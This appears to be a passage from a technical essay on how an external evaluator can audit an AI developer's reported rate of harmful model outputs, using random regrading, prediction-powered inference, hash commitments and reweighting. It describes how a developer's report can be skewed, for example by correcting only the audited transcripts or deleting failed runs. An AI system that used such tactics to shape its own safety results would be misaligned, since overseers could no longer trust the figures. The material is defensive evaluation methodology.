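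Statisticians disagree about how much this inflation matters. Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, argue that error rates at fixed conditions may not suit the aims of a Bayesian analysis, and that an analyst worried about violated assumptions might do better to change the model of the data. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) describes a trend towards less strict control of the error rate in regulatory submissions. Inflation is more acceptable when it comes from a large amount of valid earlier data than when it comes from a poor choice of studies, but an evaluator often cannot tell which of these a developer's report resembles.

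An intermediate policy is to agree beforehand on how much the type I error rate may be inflated. Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider (2022), in *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation*, propose a dynamic method with an enforceable upper limit on the error rate. Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, tie the permitted inflation to how strongly the external and current data conflict. Simulation is a more general check. *Dynamic borrowing from historical controls via the synthetic prior with covariates* (2024) points out that a regulator who wants stricter control can require calibration under the specific scenarios that cause concern. For a developer's report, those scenarios should include biases of 1 to 3 points in the developer's favor.

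## Randomly re-checking the developer's own records

If the developer shares all its transcripts and grades, an evaluator can regrade a random subset instead of assuming a bound on the developer's grading errors. The average change in grade across the subset estimates the correction needed for the full set, and the evaluator adds it to the developer's rate. In the example, regrading 400 of the developer's 4,000 transcripts gives an estimate of 10% with a margin of 1.6 to 1.85 points, compared with 2.9 points for 400 fresh runs alone.

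### Adding the average correction

Let g be the developer's grade for a transcript and y the grade the evaluator would give it, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimate is

average of g over the whole file + average of (y − g) over the regraded subset.

In a random subset, every transcript has the same chance of selection. Over repeated draws, the average correction in the subset therefore centres on the average correction in the whole file, and the developer's grades cancel:

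E[average of (y − g) in the subset] = average of y in the file − average of g in the file

E[estimate] = average of g + (average of y − average of g) = average of y in the file.

Even if the developer had assigned grades at random, the estimate would still centre on the rate the evaluator would find by regrading everything. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives the same argument for opinion surveys, with an AI model's predictions in place of the developer's grades.

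Suppose the evaluator regrades 400 of the 4,000 transcripts. It changes 10 of them (2.5%) from harmless to harmful and 2 (0.5%) from harmful to harmless. The average correction is +2 percentage points, so the estimate is 8 + 2 = 10%.

### The margin of error

For n regraded transcripts out of N, the variance of the estimate is

(1 − n/N) × S²/n,

where S² is the variance of the corrections. A correction is +1 in 2.5% of cases, −1 in 0.5% and zero in the rest, so S² is 0.025 + 0.005 − 0.02² = 0.0296. The first factor is 0.9, because the evaluator has already checked a tenth of the file. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.0296/400), or 0.82 points, and the half-width of the 95% interval is 1.6 points.

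That interval applies only to these 4,000 transcripts. An interval for the process that produced them must also account for variation between sets of 4,000 runs, which adds p(1 − p)/N, or 0.1 × 0.9/4,000, to the variance. The standard error rises to 0.94 points and the half-width to 1.85 points.

| Design | Half-width for the 4,000 transcripts | Half-width for the process |
|---|---|---|
| 400 regraded, with the developer's grades | 1.6 points | 1.85 points |
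| 400 regraded, ignoring the developer's grades | 2.8 points | 2.9 points |
| 400 fresh runs | | 2.9 points |
| All 4,000 regraded | 0 | 0.9 points |

The 400 regraded transcripts are as informative about the process's rate as about 1,000 fresh runs. But both intervals still include the 9% limit. If the estimate stayed at 10%, the evaluator would have to regrade about 890 transcripts to show that the rate in the file is above 9%. To show the same for the process, it would need about 2,700 regraded transcripts, or about 3,500 fresh runs if it used fresh runs alone.

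### The difference estimator and prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians have used this method, called the difference estimator, since the 1970s. They start with a rough value for every unit in a population, measure the true value for a random sample, and use the average difference to correct the total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues brought the method to machine learning in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), with a model's predictions as the rough values and human labels as the measurements. They note that their estimator of an average is the difference estimator, and extend the approach to medians and regression coefficients. Mozer sets out the equivalence in full in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026).

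The two traditions calculate the margin slightly differently. Survey statisticians usually treat the file as fixed, which gives the 1.6 points. Prediction-powered inference treats it as a sample from a wider population, which gives 1.85 points. Mozer's formula for a subset drawn from such a file mistakenly uses the variance of the original grades, 0.08 × 0.92, instead of the variance of the true outcomes used in the derivation above. It gives 1.81 points, so the mistake makes little difference here.

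Poor grades can make the estimate noisy, but they do not bias it. If the developer had flagged 8% of transcripts at random, the half-width for the file would be 3.8 points, wider than the 2.8 points from ignoring its grades. Multiplying the developer's grades by a weight λ wherever they appear in the formula fixes this. The best λ is the slope from a regression of y on g, which is close to zero for useless grades. Survey statisticians call the result the generalised regression estimator, and machine-learning researchers call it PPI++. In the example λ is 0.91, and the half-width barely changes.

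*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* shows how much the weight can matter. The researchers drew repeated 10% samples from 9,324 benchmark questions to estimate one model's accuracy on each of 34 types of task. With labels alone, the typical error was 8.2 points. When they used another model's right and wrong answers as predictions, the error rose to about 10.5 points without a weight but stayed at 8.0 to 8.2 with one. A better predictor, the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, lowered the error to 7.4.

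With the best weight and a large file, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the two sets of grades. The example assumes a correlation of 0.82, which may be optimistic. The better predictor in the benchmark study had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4's labels increased the effective number of human labels by up to 50%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. With a correlation of 0.6, the half-width for the file in the example would be 2.2 points instead of 1.6.

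### Why the 15% limit does not apply

From the two totals alone, we can't tell whether the developer's 8% reflects a true rate of 8% with no bias or a true rate of 10% with a bias of −2 points. Because of this, no valid interval can be more than 15% shorter on average than the interval from the independent sample alone.

Linked records help distinguish these two explanations. The evaluator's corrections will roughly cancel if the developer's grades are right on average, but if the grades understate the rate by 2 points, about 8 more of the 400 transcripts will change to harmful than to harmless. The comparison is also less noisy, because a transcript that is harmful in both sets of grades contributes nothing to the difference. In two separate samples, the number of such transcripts varies by chance in each, which adds noise to both totals. Regrading estimates the grading bias with a standard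 error of 0.82 points, compared with 1.56 points when the bias is estimated from the gap between the two totals.

Regrading individual records also makes it useful to subtract the estimated bias, because the result still uses the developer's grades for the 3,600 transcripts that the evaluator did not check. With only two totals, the subtraction just returns the evaluator's own figure.

The random draw is essential because, if the developer chose which 400 transcripts to check, the corrections in them might not resemble those needed in the other 3,600.

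### Errors that regrading leaves in place

The estimate centres on the rate the evaluator's grading would give for this file. That rate can still differ from the target rate θ if the developer tested an earlier checkpoint, used an unrepresentative mix of prompts, left runs out or handed over the best of several evaluations. The evaluator could find nothing to correct in such a file because every transcript in it could have the right grade. The estimate also excludes any harm that the evaluator's graders overlook.

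If the file includes every type of prompt but in the wrong proportions, the evaluator can reweight the corrected grades to the target mix. If some types are missing, the evaluator needs fresh runs on prompts of those types. To address the remaining problems, the evaluator needs either control over how the file is produced or new runs on the file's prompts.

### Fixing the file before the draw

A developer that knew which 400 transcripts the evaluator would check could correct the grades of those 400 and leave the rest alone. The evaluator would find no errors and report 8%. The developer therefore has to commit to a final version of the file before the evaluator chooses the subset. It can do so by publishing a hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. The evaluator then draws the subset using random numbers that neither party could have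 predicted.

A re-check can reveal missing runs only if the developer also commits to a list of planned runs before starting and the file contains an entry for each, including those that crashed. Gupta (2026), an independent researcher, kept records of this kind for a small study, *The Delegation Blind Spot*. Gupta committed the design before sending 4,800 requests to two dated model versions, then kept the exact requests, the model versions the provider returned, the errors and the hashes of source files. Seventeen requests failed, and Gupta recorded them as failures without retrying.

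Take the earlier case in which 200 of the developer's 4,200 runs timed out. If the file lists them, the evaluator can rerun a random 40 with a longer time limit. If 20 of those give harmful answers, the estimate for all 4,200 is

(4,000 × 10% + 200 × 50%) / 4,200 = 11.9%,

with a half-width of about 1.7 points. If the developer had deleted the 200 entries and no prior list existed, the estimate would have stayed at 10%.

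A hash proves that the file has not changed since the developer published the hash, but not that the transcripts came from the stated model or that the developer did not run the same plan several times in private.

### Rerunning a random subset of prompts

The evaluator can check the model version by drawing 400 prompts from the file, running them on the released model and grading the new answers. The correction for each prompt is now the new result minus the developer's original grade. The same two-line proof applies, so the estimate centres on the released model's rate on the file's prompts. This removes errors caused by an old checkpoint, different settings, a different number of attempts and careless grading.

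This widens the interval, because two runs on the same prompt can differ by chance. Suppose that half of the variance of a single run lies between prompts, that the checkpoint is the right one, and that the developer's grader makes the same mistakes as before. The best weight is now 0.46, which gives a half-width for the process of about 2.7 points, only slightly better than the 2.9 points from 400 fresh runs alone. A weight of 1 would give 3.0 points, which is worse than ignoring the developer's results.

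Regrading is therefore most useful when the main doubt is about the grading and other records establish which model the developer tested. If the model version is in doubt, new runs are necessary. Drawing the prompts for those runs from the target population instead of the developer's file would also remove any bias from the choice of prompts.

### Unequal sampling with known probabilities

The evaluator can give transcripts different chances of selection, as long as it knows each chance and divides each correction by it. It can therefore concentrate on transcripts where errors are likely. Suppose a second automatic grader flags 400 of the transcripts that the developer called harmless, and these contain 80 of the 100 missed cases. The best allocation makes the number regraded in each group, flagged and unflagged, proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its corrections.

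| Group | Transcripts | Errors in the group | Number regraded | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded harmful | 320 | 20 | 63 | 20% |
| Graded harmless, suspicious | 400 | 80 | 130 | 33% |
| Graded harmless, not suspicious | 3,280 | 20 | 207 | 6% |

The half-width for the file falls from 1.6 to 1.1 points with the same 400 regradings. But an evaluator who averaged the corrections without adjusting for the unequal chances would add about 5.8 points instead of 2 and report nearly 14%.

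Unknown chances of selection cause bias that a larger sample does not remove. The smoothing study tested this with 68,371 user ratings of chatbot answers. It sampled rejected answers at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. Although the correlation between an answer's selection and its rating was only 0.029, the bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value well below 95% of the time. Adding predictions did not help, because the corrections came from the same skewed sample.

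Grouping answers can also make an estimate less accurate if the labels are badly allocated between the groups. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels split equally between the groups, the typical error was 4.56 points, compared with about 2.8 for a plain random sample of 200. The equal split did worse because most answers fell into a few high-confidence groups, which it sampled too thinly. Allocating labels in proportion to group size reduced the typical error to 2.46 points, close to the 2.41 of the best possible allocation.

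In practice, the evaluator does not know where the errors are. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) uses a first random wave of audits to estimate the best allocation for a second. The gain in its simulation was modest, because auditing every episode with equal probability gave a variance only about 8% above the best possible. Proportional or equal-probability sampling is a sensible default unless the evaluator has a good signal of where the errors are.

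### Few corrections and repeated looks

The estimate is unbiased at any sample size, but the 95% interval relies on the normal approximation. In the example, with about 12 expected corrections, its coverage for the file is between 93% and 94%. If a better grader missed only 20 harmful transcripts in the whole file and wrongly flagged none, the evaluator would find no errors in 12% of audits and report a margin of zero, and overall coverage would be about 88%. An exact calculation based on counts avoids this. If the evaluator finds no missed cases among 400 transcripts, the file could still contain up to 34 of them at the usual 2.5% error rate.

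Concentrating the re-checks on suspicious transcripts makes this problem worse. In 27% of audits using the design with three groups, the evaluator would find no errors in the largest group and would then understate its uncertainty.

In published simulations, coverage falls slightly short of its target. In the smoothing study's benchmark, with about 27 labels per task type, coverage was between 93% and 95% for every method. Choi and colleagues cite work showing that with few labels, estimating the weight on the predictions can add substantial uncertainty. They also use Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any sample size and distribution, but it would give a margin of 13.6 points for the corrections in the example.

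Checking results as they come in and stopping when the interval looks decisive is more damaging. Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary intervals after each of up to 3,000 episodes. The intervals contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of 200 simulated audits. A confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals designed for repeated checking, did so in 99.5%. An evaluator who regrades in batches needs such a method or a sample size fixed in advance.

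All of these tests used data with known or simulated labels, and none was an audit of a developer's own safety results.

### Corrections carried over from another model

Regrading 400 transcripts for each new model takes time, so an evaluator might measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them. In the example, the developer's grader catches 75% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.56% of harmless ones. For any rate of flagged answers, the corrected rate is

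(flagged rate − 0.56%) / (75% − 0.56%),

which turns 8% into 10%. Suppose the next model also has a flagged rate of 8%, but its harmful answers are subtler and the grader catches only half of them. The true rate is then 15.1%, and the old correction still gives 10%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, defend reuse when the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is truly correct. They show that under that condition this correction stays valid even if the labelled answers come from a different population than the test answers, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. That advantage doesn't matter when the evaluator draws the labelled subset at random from the file under audit, because the two populations are the same.

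There is also evidence against their assumption. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which three automatic judges recognised 84 to 88% of web agents' successes when the agents' records were short, but only 18 to 48% when they were long. In their own partly synthetic test with four agents, a carried-over correction was wrong by up to 24.5 points and its intervals had 1.6% coverage, even though it used the exact error rates from the calibration data. Randomly auditing each agent kept the bias below 0.3 points and gave 94 to 95% coverage.

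Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure with real answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than another. With a shared correction, the estimates from two judges put it 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, and both intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other. The same formula with separate labelled answers from each model still put it 0.2 and 6.6 points behind, with intervals roughly 100 points wide. Only the weighted version of prediction-powered inference, also with separate labels, gave the right sign, but its four estimates were 13 to 15 points and three of the intervals missed the true difference. All four intervals are for the same models and questions, so one unrepresentative set of labelled answers could explain all three misses.

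Even without reuse, calibrating a judge is often a poor use of human labels. Choi and colleagues compared it with labelling a random sample directly, on the generous assumption that the judge's decisions were free and unlimited. Calibration needed fewer labels for only 6 of 56 model-judge pairs. Calibrating one judge that agreed with the answer key 84% of the time would still have taken four times as many labels as direct labelling, because the judge marked too many wrong answers as correct.

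Pooling the corrections from two models also biases a comparison between them. Mozer shows that a single average correction cancels out when one model's rate is subtracted from the other's, which leaves a bias equal to the difference between the two models' average grading errors. Regrading more transcripts does not reduce this bias. To find out whether a new checkpoint is safer than the last one, an evaluator has to draw a random subset from each model's file and correct each rate separately.
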